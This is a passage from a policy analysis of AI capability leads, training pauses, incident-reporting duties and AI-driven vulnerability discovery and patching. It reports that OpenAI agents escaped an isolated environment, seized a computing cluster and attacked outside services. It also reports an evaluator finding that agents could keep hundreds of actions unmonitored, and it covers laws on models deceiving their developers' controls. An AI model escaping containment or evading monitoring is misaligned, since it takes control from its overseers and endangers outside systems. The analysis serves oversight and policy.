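| Three-month pause | | Leader reaches it | Follower reaches it | 3 months |

The pause halves the lead but doesn't make the follower's model arrive any sooner. Criminals who need an unrestricted model wait until month 6 with or without the pause, and those who would have tricked the leader's model wait three months longer. Defenders lose three months with the leader's model. If they already know what is coming, they can still spend those months on work that doesn't need the model, such as replacing old systems.

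Followers are rarely fully independent. If the leader pauses for s months and a share c of the delay passes on to the follower, because it was waiting for the leader's methods or outputs, then

change in lead = −(1 − c) × s

change in the follower's arrival = c × s

With c = 2/3, a three-month pause delays the follower by two months and so shortens the lead by one. The more a follower copies, the less a pause shortens the lead. But if a leader pauses for longer than its lead over an independent follower, the follower reaches the capability first, and it may have no duty to test for the capability or warn anyone.

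Holding back a finished model differs from pausing its training because the lead has already begun. Followers have no outputs to copy while the model is held back, so the delay can lengthen the lead. Defenders benefit only if the developer tells them what the model can do.

OpenAI both paused training and held back a release in 2026. In August it paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Axios reported that part of the training was paused for two weeks. In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, for 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Late that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for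 October over safety concerns.

There appears to be no published measurement of what any of this did to the gap, and one would be hard to make. Eleven days is 5 to 9% of a four-to-seven-month lag, while a change of definition alone moved Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag by two months. A pause at one company also doesn't stop other leaders, and a follower's lag is measured from whichever closed model reached the same capability first. Shelving the release could matter more if the model stays unreleased, but the effect would appear only once a follower matched that model, which outsiders can't test.

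The September pause brought some security benefits. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, then closed the routes they found to the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

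### Should a rule slow the leader at all?

The best argument against a rule on leaders is that followers outside the rule give up nothing in return. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a safe organisation could gain time by investing more, because it would have highly capable systems long before everyone else. The lag formula also gives a longer lead for more investment. With k = 6, raising a leader's budget from 10 times the follower's to 50 times raises the lag from 15 months to 26. On this view, a rule that takes time or money from a careful leader loses months that defenders could have used, and may hand the lead to someone less careful.

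But speeding up also brings forward the attacks and accidents that come from the leader's own models, which in 2025 and 2026 happened before followers caught up. A faster leader also gives followers more to copy, so it loses part of the extra lead unless it guards its outputs and weights. The extra months are useful only if the leader uses them for safety work, which competition with other leaders may prevent.

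The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, tries to combine the two positions. It wants the United States to extend its lead through tighter chip controls, action against distillation and better protection of weights. The United States would then use the extra time to manage the risks of AI systems that do AI research. If such research crossed a danger threshold, developers would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety work or to spreading existing capabilities. One of the institute's conditions is that policies shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

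The case for a rule is fairly strong when the delay is short. Suppose that a duty to secure weights delays the leader by two weeks but not its followers, and that a theft would otherwise end a six-month lead at once. The duty then lengthens the expected lead if it lowers the chance of theft by more than about 8 percentage points (0.5 months ÷ 6 months). A six-month halt to training would be much harder to justify, because it could use up the whole lead unless followers slowed down too.

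## Evaluations and notices: turning a lead into a warning

Defenders can start work only when someone tells them what a new model can do, or when they have good reason to expect it. Any lead time that passes before then goes unused. This wait makes up most of D in the formula for the usable lead, U = L − D − S.

The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois contain duties that might shorten it. These duties mostly require a developer to report how much compute a model used, what the developer had concluded about the model by its release, or what harm the model has done. None clearly requires a developer to tell anyone promptly when it finds a particular dangerous capability, such as building exploits unaided.

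### The European duties

The AI Act requires the earliest notice. Under Article 52, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets the test for systemic risk, or once the developer knows that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*, text as of 27 July 2026). Developers usually plan their compute before training starts, so this notice can arrive months before the model is finished. But the notice only has to show that the model meets the legal test, and a compute figure may be enough. A bank's security team could do nothing with a compute figure alone, even if the Commission passed it on.

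More useful information comes later. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks before they place it on the market. They also have two days to report that a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

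The European Union's *Article 55* requires the Commission to keep what it receives under these duties confidential. This protects trade secrets and keeps attackers from reading about unaddressed risks, but it also means a software maker has no right to see a report about its own products.

A leading developer that keeps its best model off the European market may not have to report to the AI Office. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. In spring 2026, Anthropic was apparently withholding Mythos Preview from the EU, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. European hospitals and banks ran much the same software as American ones, so they needed the warning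 even if no one in Europe could use the model.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information or access until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Mythos Preview had reached its first outside users almost four months earlier.

### The three American states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). That law and New York's RAISE Act take effect on 1 January 2027. Both copy California's compute and revenue thresholds and much of its wording. All three laws require developers to publish a report when a model comes out, send the state regular summaries about internal use, and report incidents.

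Only the release report has to be published. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may publish the report on the day of release, when attackers can also start using the model. It may also redact anything that would endanger its trade secrets, its security or the public.

Managed access could bring that date forward. In AGORA's text of SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving vetted companies a model to search their own software for flaws would probably count. In the invented timeline of 2031, the report would then be due 70 days sooner, by 1 April, when defenders got access, instead of 10 June, when the public did. A reluctant developer could still argue that its partners were only evaluating the model.

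The summaries about internal use can cover a model that nobody outside the developer has seen. Large developers must normally send them every three months, so a finding made at a random point in the quarter would wait about six weeks on average. The longest wait, three months, would use up most of a four-month lead in cyber capability. The summaries also deal with the risks of the developer's own use, such as a model that gets around its overseers, and need not discuss what criminals could do once a follower's model has the same skill.

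Incident reports are due sooner. California allows 15 days from discovery. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours. All three states require notice within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's normal deadline is 12 days longer than the other two, about a tenth of a four-month lead, so the difference matters somewhat.

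What counts as an incident matters more. The three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

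A developer that discovers a new hacking ability in its model has no incident to report under this definition. A developer whose weights are stolen also has nothing to report until somebody is hurt or a catastrophe follows. Such a theft could end the lead overnight, and defenders would want to know about it that day.

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case. The Institute for Progress recounts that OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. The agents had escaped control, but the loss-of-control part of the definition does not apply because no death or injury was reported. The deception part might apply, depending on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe. A company and a regulator could disagree about both.

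This definition fits badly with the legislators' stated aims. According to California's findings, incident reports will help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", and New York's findings contain nearly the same phrase. But the duties that follow mostly concern harm, and a warning based on harm comes late.

The table sets out who learns what, and when.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must it reach defenders? |
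|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model meets the systemic-risk test, or will | Two weeks | European Commission | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Model about to go on the EU market | Before it does | AI Office | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | Two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | New or substantially modified model | By the day of release | The public | Yes, as a summary with redactions |
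| California, New York and Illinois | Assessment of risk from internal use | Normally every three months | State office | No |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Emergency management agency and attorney general | No |

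A 24-hour report may instead go to a police force or another suitable authority. State offices that receive an incident report *may* pass it to other parts of government, but none of the three laws requires them to. The laws also don't provide for sending reports to a software company or a hospital, and the reports are exempt from public-records laws. Each state will publish anonymised yearly summaries, but the first are not due until January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Most of the leads measured so far would have ended by those dates.

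Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own safety framework. This may make the developer's other reports more reliable, but nobody will learn of a new capability from the audit alone.

### How quickly an evaluation can give an answer

Even under a perfect reporting duty, a developer can report only what it knows. D therefore cannot be shorter than the time needed to test a capability, unless somebody has forecast it.

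Hacking ability can be tested quickly. AISI had published results for two versions of Mythos Preview by the end of May 2026, less than eight weeks after the model reached its first outside users on 7 April. This gives little indication of how long the testing took, since it may have started before that date. On the simulated corporate network, the earlier version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and the later version, which Anthropic gave to its partners, did so in six. The later version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

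AISI and CAISI were faster still with Kimi K3, publishing their preliminary assessment at most 15 days after the model came out. The tradeoff was that their overall estimate was based on one benchmark.

A two-week evaluation would use about an eighth of a four-month lead, and an eight-week one nearly half. Both leave time for defenders, but the results need careful interpretation. The difference between three successes in ten attempts and six in ten could easily be chance. Part of the test suite was also too easy for Mythos Preview, so AISI could tell that the model was very capable but not exactly how capable. AISI is now building harder tests with active defences.

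Defenders also need more than a score to know what to do. The security company XBOW had ten experts test Mythos Preview, and The Decoder reports some of their more practical findings. The model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. But it did worse without access to the running system than without the code, even when the flaw was purely in the code. An organisation that learned this would know to check its live systems as well as its code. XBOW also found that giving an agent built on GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well or better for less money, a finding that defenders without Mythos Preview could act on at once.

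### A biology trial that outlasted the average lag

Biological skill takes much longer to test well. The best evidence on whether AI helps novices in a laboratory comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues ran from June to August 2025 and published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material. The main measure was how many people completed the whole sequence of tasks.

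The AI made no detectable difference. Of about 76 people in each group, four finished the sequence with AI (5.2%) and five finished without it (6.6%).

These numbers are too small to rule out a real effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 6 points in favour of the AI group. If the true effect were 6 points in favour of the AI group, AI would have nearly doubled the completion rate. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help.

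About eight months passed between the start of the trial and publication. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months in general capability for the period up to October 2025. On that average, anyone who waited for the published result before preparing would have started about five months after followers had caught up with the models in the trial. Private benchmarks suggest a longer general lag of eight to ten months, but even then the eight months before publication would have taken up most of the lead. Nobody has measured the lag in biology.

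Leading developers also released GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 between the end of the trial and its publication. There appears to be no published laboratory trial of this kind with models from 2026. A null result for an old model can reassure people about a new one only if the new one is not much better at the task.

### Acting before the strong evidence arrives

Other tests of biological skill are faster, and their results are more alarming. The Institute for Progress cites research in which models significantly outperformed human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. A developer can run such a test on the day training ends. But the test doesn't measure performance at a bench, where a novice may contaminate a sample without noticing, so an expert-level score is consistent with a null result in the laboratory.

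A government has to choose between acting on quick tests that may be wrong and waiting for trials that may finish too late. Suppose a lead lasts nine months and defenders need one month to get ready. Acting on a two-week test leaves seven and a half months of usable lead, while waiting for an eight-month trial leaves none.

How sure they need to be depends on what they plan to do. If a measure costs C and would prevent harm worth B if the danger is real, it is worth taking when

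p > C ÷ B

where p is the probability that the danger is real. A measure that costs a tenth of the harm it would prevent is worth taking at anything above a 10% chance. Buying masks, which are useful in an ordinary epidemic too, may pass this test on the strength of a questionnaire. Restricting what researchers can order or publish costs much more and may have to wait for better evidence.

This suggests using quick tests to trigger cheap preparations and trials to decide whether to continue with expensive ones. Starting trials earlier would also help. A developer could begin one while a model is still in testing and tell the government the interim results months before a paper appears. None of the four laws specifically requires a laboratory trial, although the European duty to evaluate is broad enough that a developer might choose to run one.

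### Why a forecast can lengthen the buffer

Toner also counts such trials among the work that improves forecasts and so enlarges the adaptation buffer. A trial that ends too late to warn people about the model it tested can still show how far novices are from success, which steps they fail at and how quickly newer models are removing those obstacles. A series of trials could let people prepare for a model before it is trained.

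With a six-month lead, a month of start-up time and a forecast six months before the capability exists (so that D is −6), defenders have

U = 6 − (−6) − 1 = 11 months

A forecast can therefore be worth more than most rules could add to the lead itself, and it doesn't delay anyone's model.

Before the trial, Toner judged that models able to help novices make known pathogens were clearly coming soon. The null result doesn't prove her wrong, because she was forecasting, not describing the models of the day. But it does show how hard it is to predict when such models will arrive. Preparing two years early for a real threat mostly gains time, but after several forecasts fail to come true, the next one may get less attention and less money.

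Forecasts of cyber capability have erred in the other direction. AISI tracks the time horizon at which models complete 80% of hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. An eightfold increase in the horizon takes three doublings, or 24 months at the November rate and about 14 at the February rate. That ten-month difference is longer than any of the measured lags in cyber capability. Defenders can still use a forecast with errors this large to decide what to prepare for, but they should not schedule the work to finish just before the expected date.

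### Do the rules add to what developers already do?

The clearest warning of 2026 came about largely without these laws, and a sceptic can fairly cite it as evidence that they added little. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and limited it to roughly 50 companies through Project Glasswing, and British and American government bodies tested it. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in effect, and the Commission could not yet enforce its own. California's law applied, but it did not require Anthropic to withhold the model, choose defenders to receive it or submit it for government testing.

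California's legislature found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes the same point. A rule is meant to make less willing leading developers do what others already do voluntarily.

A rule requiring leading developers to give warning could be worth having even if few of them would otherwise stay silent. Suppose one leader in five would stay silent for three months without the rule. If the rule always worked, it would bring the warning forward by three months in those cases, or by 18 days on average across all leaders.

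The weakness of this reply is that the laws do not require the conduct that made the April warning useful. A less willing leader could comply with all three state laws by publishing a redacted summary on release day. The nearest requirement is that developers follow their own published frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to withhold a model that crosses some threshold, the promise becomes legally binding. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. In New York, the penalty for breaking the promise is at most $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The larger sum is 0.6% of the revenue at which a company starts to count as a large developer.

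Voluntary practice also leaves a gap. A company has a commercial reason to announce that its model is too powerful to release, and some critics dismissed the restrictions on Mythos Preview as publicity. It has much less reason to announce that its agents escaped, that its safeguards failed or that someone stole its weights. Rules are likely to add most where the news is embarrassing. The incident duties are aimed at such news, so the requirement of death or injury greatly reduces their value.

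Companies can also choose whom to warn. While Anthropic was apparently keeping Mythos Preview from the EU, OpenAI approached the EU about early access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Decoder sees this contrast as a sign of how much the EU depends on the goodwill of American companies. If developers had a legal duty to inform the Commission about a capability, regardless of where they offered the model, Europe's warning would depend less on which company was ahead.

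Four dates for each dangerous capability would help settle the disagreement: when the developer found it, when it told a government, when it told the people who could act, and when they acted. If large developers covered by the rules shortened the delays between these dates after the duties took effect, while smaller developers outside the rules did not, the rules would probably deserve some credit. A single case would also be informative if a developer disclosed in a mandatory summary a finding it had kept from the public, and the state then warned somebody in time. If the summaries contain only what companies have already announced, the sceptic is right.

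Almost none of this will be public under the present laws. The summaries about internal use are confidential, and the yearly state reports need only cover incidents, without names. The Institute for Progress argues that policymakers can't judge the risks of automated AI research well from open letters and companies' private studies, and it wants Congress to pass laws on transparency and incident reporting. For warning time, it would be enough for regulators to publish the four dates for each capability a year later, when the dates would no longer help an attacker.

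## Patching software inside the lead

A warning about a new hacking capability protects people only after their software is patched. Somebody has to find each flaw, confirm that it is real, write a fix, release it and install it on every machine that runs the program, and different people often do these steps. A fix is in time only if all five steps finish before followers catch up, which has taken about four to seven months in cyber capability.

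In spring 2026, Mozilla found and fixed a flaw that had been in its Firefox browser for 15 years. The flaw was in the code that handles the caption on a group of form fields, and only a precise combination of rare conditions could trigger it. An AI system found that combination and built a test that reproduced the fault. Engineers then wrote a fix, reviewed it and released it, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Each user's browser downloaded the update in the background but kept running the old code until the user restarted it.

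### Mozilla's early access

Mozilla's work with Anthropic began before Mythos Preview. Early in 2026 Anthropic searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 and found 22 security flaws in two weeks. By Anthropic's account, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the program while staff were still checking and submitting the first flaw. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the problems in Firefox 148, released on 24 February.

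Mozilla then built its own search system, which assigns each copy of a model one file and requires it to prove any suspected flaw with a working test. For memory errors, the most common kind of serious browser flaw, an existing tool can check whether the test triggers a real error. Requiring proof nearly eliminated the false alarms that had made earlier AI reports a burden. Mozilla's engineers had seen fewer than 15 false alarms by early May, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026).

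Using an early version of Mythos Preview, the system found 271 more flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw. An attacker usually needs several such flaws to take over a computer, because Firefox isolates web pages from the rest of the machine. Mozilla generally assumes that all serious flaws are exploitable in practice and spends its time fixing them instead of checking.

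The difference between the two models explains only part of the rise from 22 flaws to 271, since Mozilla was also improving its search system in the same weeks. That system had already found what Mozilla calls an impressive number of flaws with Opus 4.6, which anyone could use. A software maker without early access to Mythos Preview could therefore have done part of this work.

In all, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April. Outsiders reported 41 of them. Besides the 271, Mozilla found 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older techniques. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for roughly 308 of the 423, or 73%. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* equates the April total with the previous 14 months. Mozilla's monthly counts, which ran at 20 to 30 through 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026,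 bear this out:

12 × 25 + 2 × 65 = 430

More than 100 people contributed code to this effort, and Mozilla describes long days over several months. It increased fixes about seventeenfold over the 2025 rate because it could move engineers from other work, but few software projects have a hundred people to reassign.

Mozilla also started early. Firefox 150 came out about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fixes in the two preceding versions had typically waited 19 days for release, so Mozilla had probably finished many of the 271 fixes before the public knew the model existed. In the usable-lead formula, Mozilla's delay D was close to zero or negative.

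Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that this kind of work favours defenders in the long run. Attackers used to benefit from flaws that took experts months to find, and a machine that finds them with little effort removes that advantage. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that developers could "finally find them all".

They had not found them all by November. OpenAI runs its own early-access programme, Daybreak, which gives approved defenders models with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI's researchers used the newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run.

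The April effort may still have succeeded despite the 81 flaws, because patching inside a lead is meant to remove the flaws a follower can find, and a follower at the level of Mythos Preview might be unable to find these. But defenders have to repeat the work for each new level of capability, and the leads may overlap. Mozilla was still fixing flaws at a high rate in the autumn. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws, including 108 high-severity ones and 41 that OpenAI reported, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. That total can't be compared with those for earlier releases, because Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each memory flaw its own staff find, where it used to group them. Counts of published flaws are also an unreliable measure of security because companies needn't publish the flaws they find themselves, according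 to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*.

### Project Glasswing and its backlog

Mozilla could fix flaws about as fast as the model found them. Most of the open-source projects that Anthropic searched could not.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing together with Mythos Preview. Its first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Anthropic offered credits for the work. According to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they considered high or critical after a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. The update doesn't give the number of flaws the partners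 had fixed. Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days of the launch, but the only public reporting appears to be this update and Anthropic's online records.

The figures for open-source software are more complete. Anthropic searched for flaws in more than 1,000 projects, many maintained by volunteers, whose code other companies build into their products. The table shows how far work on the flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity had progressed by 22 May.

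| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reports a serious flaw | 6,202 |
| Security experts have checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirm that it is real | 1,587 |
| They confirm that it is both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic has told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers have patched it | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic passed on without expert checks, at the maintainers' request. Nearly three-quarters of the reported flaws were still unchecked, and maintainers had patched 14% of those they knew about. Anthropic says the number of patches was low because maintainers were still within the customary 90 days, some patch flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

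Anthropic says that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average probably covers only finished patches and leaves out the other 455 flaws, which were still open. If so, it is too short, for the same reason that an average of finished follower lags is too short.

Companies patching their own code went much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells to businesses, used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic doesn't say how serious these flaws were, so the comparison is rough. But its explanation for the difference is plausible. A company can tell its own staff to change its code, while a volunteer has to understand a stranger's report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing for thousands of users.

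An outside check nearly five months after the launch found the backlog still growing. In Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger. Of 26,153 findings of every severity, about 2,500 had reached a maintainer, and the ledger marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes. The ledger had received only two bulk updates, which may explain part of the difference, but even 421 is under 2% of the findings.

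At about 500 reports a month, Anthropic would need almost four more years to pass on the rest, though many of them don't deserve the attention. Where the ledger gives both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The unfixed share therefore overstates the remaining danger. A model's findings also need a lot of checking before they become useful reports, since nobody can tell beforehand which half to ignore. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details.

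While a flaw goes unreported, an attacker could find it too. Eighteen of the findings in the ledger already had patches by the time Anthropic reported them. Some of these fixes may have been accidental, but others probably came from people who had found the same flaw independently. People who find a flaw customarily give the developer up to 90 days before publishing it, on the assumption that probably nobody else has found it. The security expert Himanshu Anand argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that this assumption no longer holds.

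The same pressure appeared across the industry, which fits the jump in disclosures Epoch AI counted in April and May. Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* (2026) describes Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Oracle as fixing near-record numbers of bugs or releasing patches faster. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions, according to a post on the Android Enterprise Community forum.

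People who can judge a report or approve a change are now the scarce resource, as experts who could find a flaw were before 2026. Having AI write the fixes helps only partly, because someone still has to review them. In mid-November Mozilla began requiring outside contributors to get approval before submitting most fixes. Root.cz's *Mozilla zpřísnila pravidla pro přispívání do Firefoxu* reports that Mozilla cited the burden that unsolicited, often AI-assisted changes put on its reviewers.

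### Release and installation times

A finished fix waits for the next release. If a company releases every T days and a fix is ready at a random moment, the average wait is

wait = T ÷ 2

Google's move from fortnightly to weekly security updates for Chrome in 2023 cut the average wait for a finished fix from 7 days to 3.5, a saving that matches Google's own figure. Testing adds to that wait. Google had once measured a gap of 35 days between a fix and its release, which fortnightly updates reduced to 15, according to BetaNews' *Google is switching to weekly Chrome updates to boost security*. By August 2026, Google was trying out two security releases a week.

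Firefox was slower at the start of 2026. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and its release, based on 18 fixes in versions 148 and 149. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly.

Microsoft normally patches Windows on the second Tuesday of each month, and sooner if a flaw is critical or attackers are already using it. Xiao and colleagues take Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates at companies, as an example of fairly fast installation. Autopatch takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart on day 11.

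Servers and business software take longer to patch. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that companies have to test a patch in case it crashes something else, and that many patches require downtime. This caution is reasonable, since a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airports around the world in 2024. Attackers don't wait for the tests. Digital Today reports that they exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in the programming tool Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes.

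Industrial controllers and medical devices take even longer to patch. Operators may be able to update them only in fixed maintenance periods, or only with software from the manufacturer, and some have guaranteed that the equipment will keep running. Xiao and colleagues name these obstacles but don't measure the delay.

| System | From finished fix to release | From release to installation |
|---|---|---|
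| Firefox | Median of 19 days in early 2026, with faster releases since | Automatic download, then a restart |
| Chrome | Weekly security releases, with two a week on trial | Automatic download, then a restart |
| Windows at a company with managed updates | Usually the next monthly release | 7 days to reach 90% of devices, forced restart on day 11 |
| Business software and servers | Depends on the supplier | Typically many weeks or months |
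| Industrial and medical equipment | Depends on the manufacturer | Next maintenance period, if the owner can update it at all |

### How a fix helps attackers

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it. During that time, an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. Turning a fix into an exploit used to take weeks of work by scarce experts. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 such exploits took a month or more. WannaCry, the malware that spread worldwide in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the patch.

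Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how much of that time is left. They gave Mythos Preview the 18 Firefox fixes, and it built working exploits for eight in about 12 hours. It finished the first in just under an hour, 18 days before users would have received the corrected browser. Opus 4.8, a public model tested without its safeguards, built two. On 21 patches for the Windows kernel, where the model couldn't see the source code, Mythos Preview built eight complete exploits at an average cost of about $2,000. It would have finished all eight before Autopatch delivered the update to any device.

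The samples are small, so eight successes in 18 or 21 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about a fifth to two-thirds. The Firefox test covered only the part of the browser that runs web pages' code, so these exploits would not have taken over a user's computer by themselves. The Windows attacks required the attacker to already have access to the machine. A criminal would still have to choose victims, reach them and avoid detection.

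Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely, and Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of them. It built a complete exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. This result should change how companies decide what to patch first, because a company that postpones patches for low-rated flaws is relying on an estimate of what human attackers would bother to do.

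In June this ability belonged mainly to a model that Anthropic was withholding, but by October people could download a model that had it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public on the day of each Firefox release. The model produced a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer without a click. It succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October (listed in KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026). Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. None of the companies that hosted the model stopped it.

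The $1,000 covers only the attack itself. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation and earlier experiments, so a criminal starting from nothing would pay more for the first success. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no successful attack. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

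The attacks on the latest versions also relied on more than the patch gap. They combined a flaw revealed by a published fix with another that nobody had yet fixed, which Mozilla closed in Firefox 159 after Epoch AI reported it. The result is therefore somewhat weaker evidence about patch gaps, because Firefox's other protections might have held without the unfixed flaw. It is more discouraging for the April effort, because months of searching with the best models available still left a flaw in Firefox that an attacker with a follower's model could use.

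Faster releases help, but weekly ones are too slow to close the gap. Suppose that a fix becomes visible at a random point between releases and ships with the next one. If an attacker needs e days and the developer releases every T days, the share of fixes that he can exploit before their release is

share = 1 − e ÷ T

For an attacker who needs two days, the share is 71% with weekly releases and 43% with two a week. For one who needs 12 hours, it is 93% and 86%, respectively. Delays in installing the releases then give attackers more time.

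Hiding the fix until it ships helps more. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to release them, and to avoid publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine. On 29 October Mozilla announced similar plans. Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla will stagger some fixes so that those for different layers of the browser's defences are less often visible together, and that it already holds back certain tests that would reveal how to trigger a flaw. Secrecy has a drawback for open-source projects, whose outside contributors normally review changes in public. It also doesn't help after the release, when anyone can compare the new program with the old one.

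Leaving a flaw unfixed would be no safer, because someone else can find it. But each published fix shows attackers where to look, so when a project publishes 400 fixes in a month, users who update late are at greater risk than in a month with few fixes.

### Which defenders get the lead

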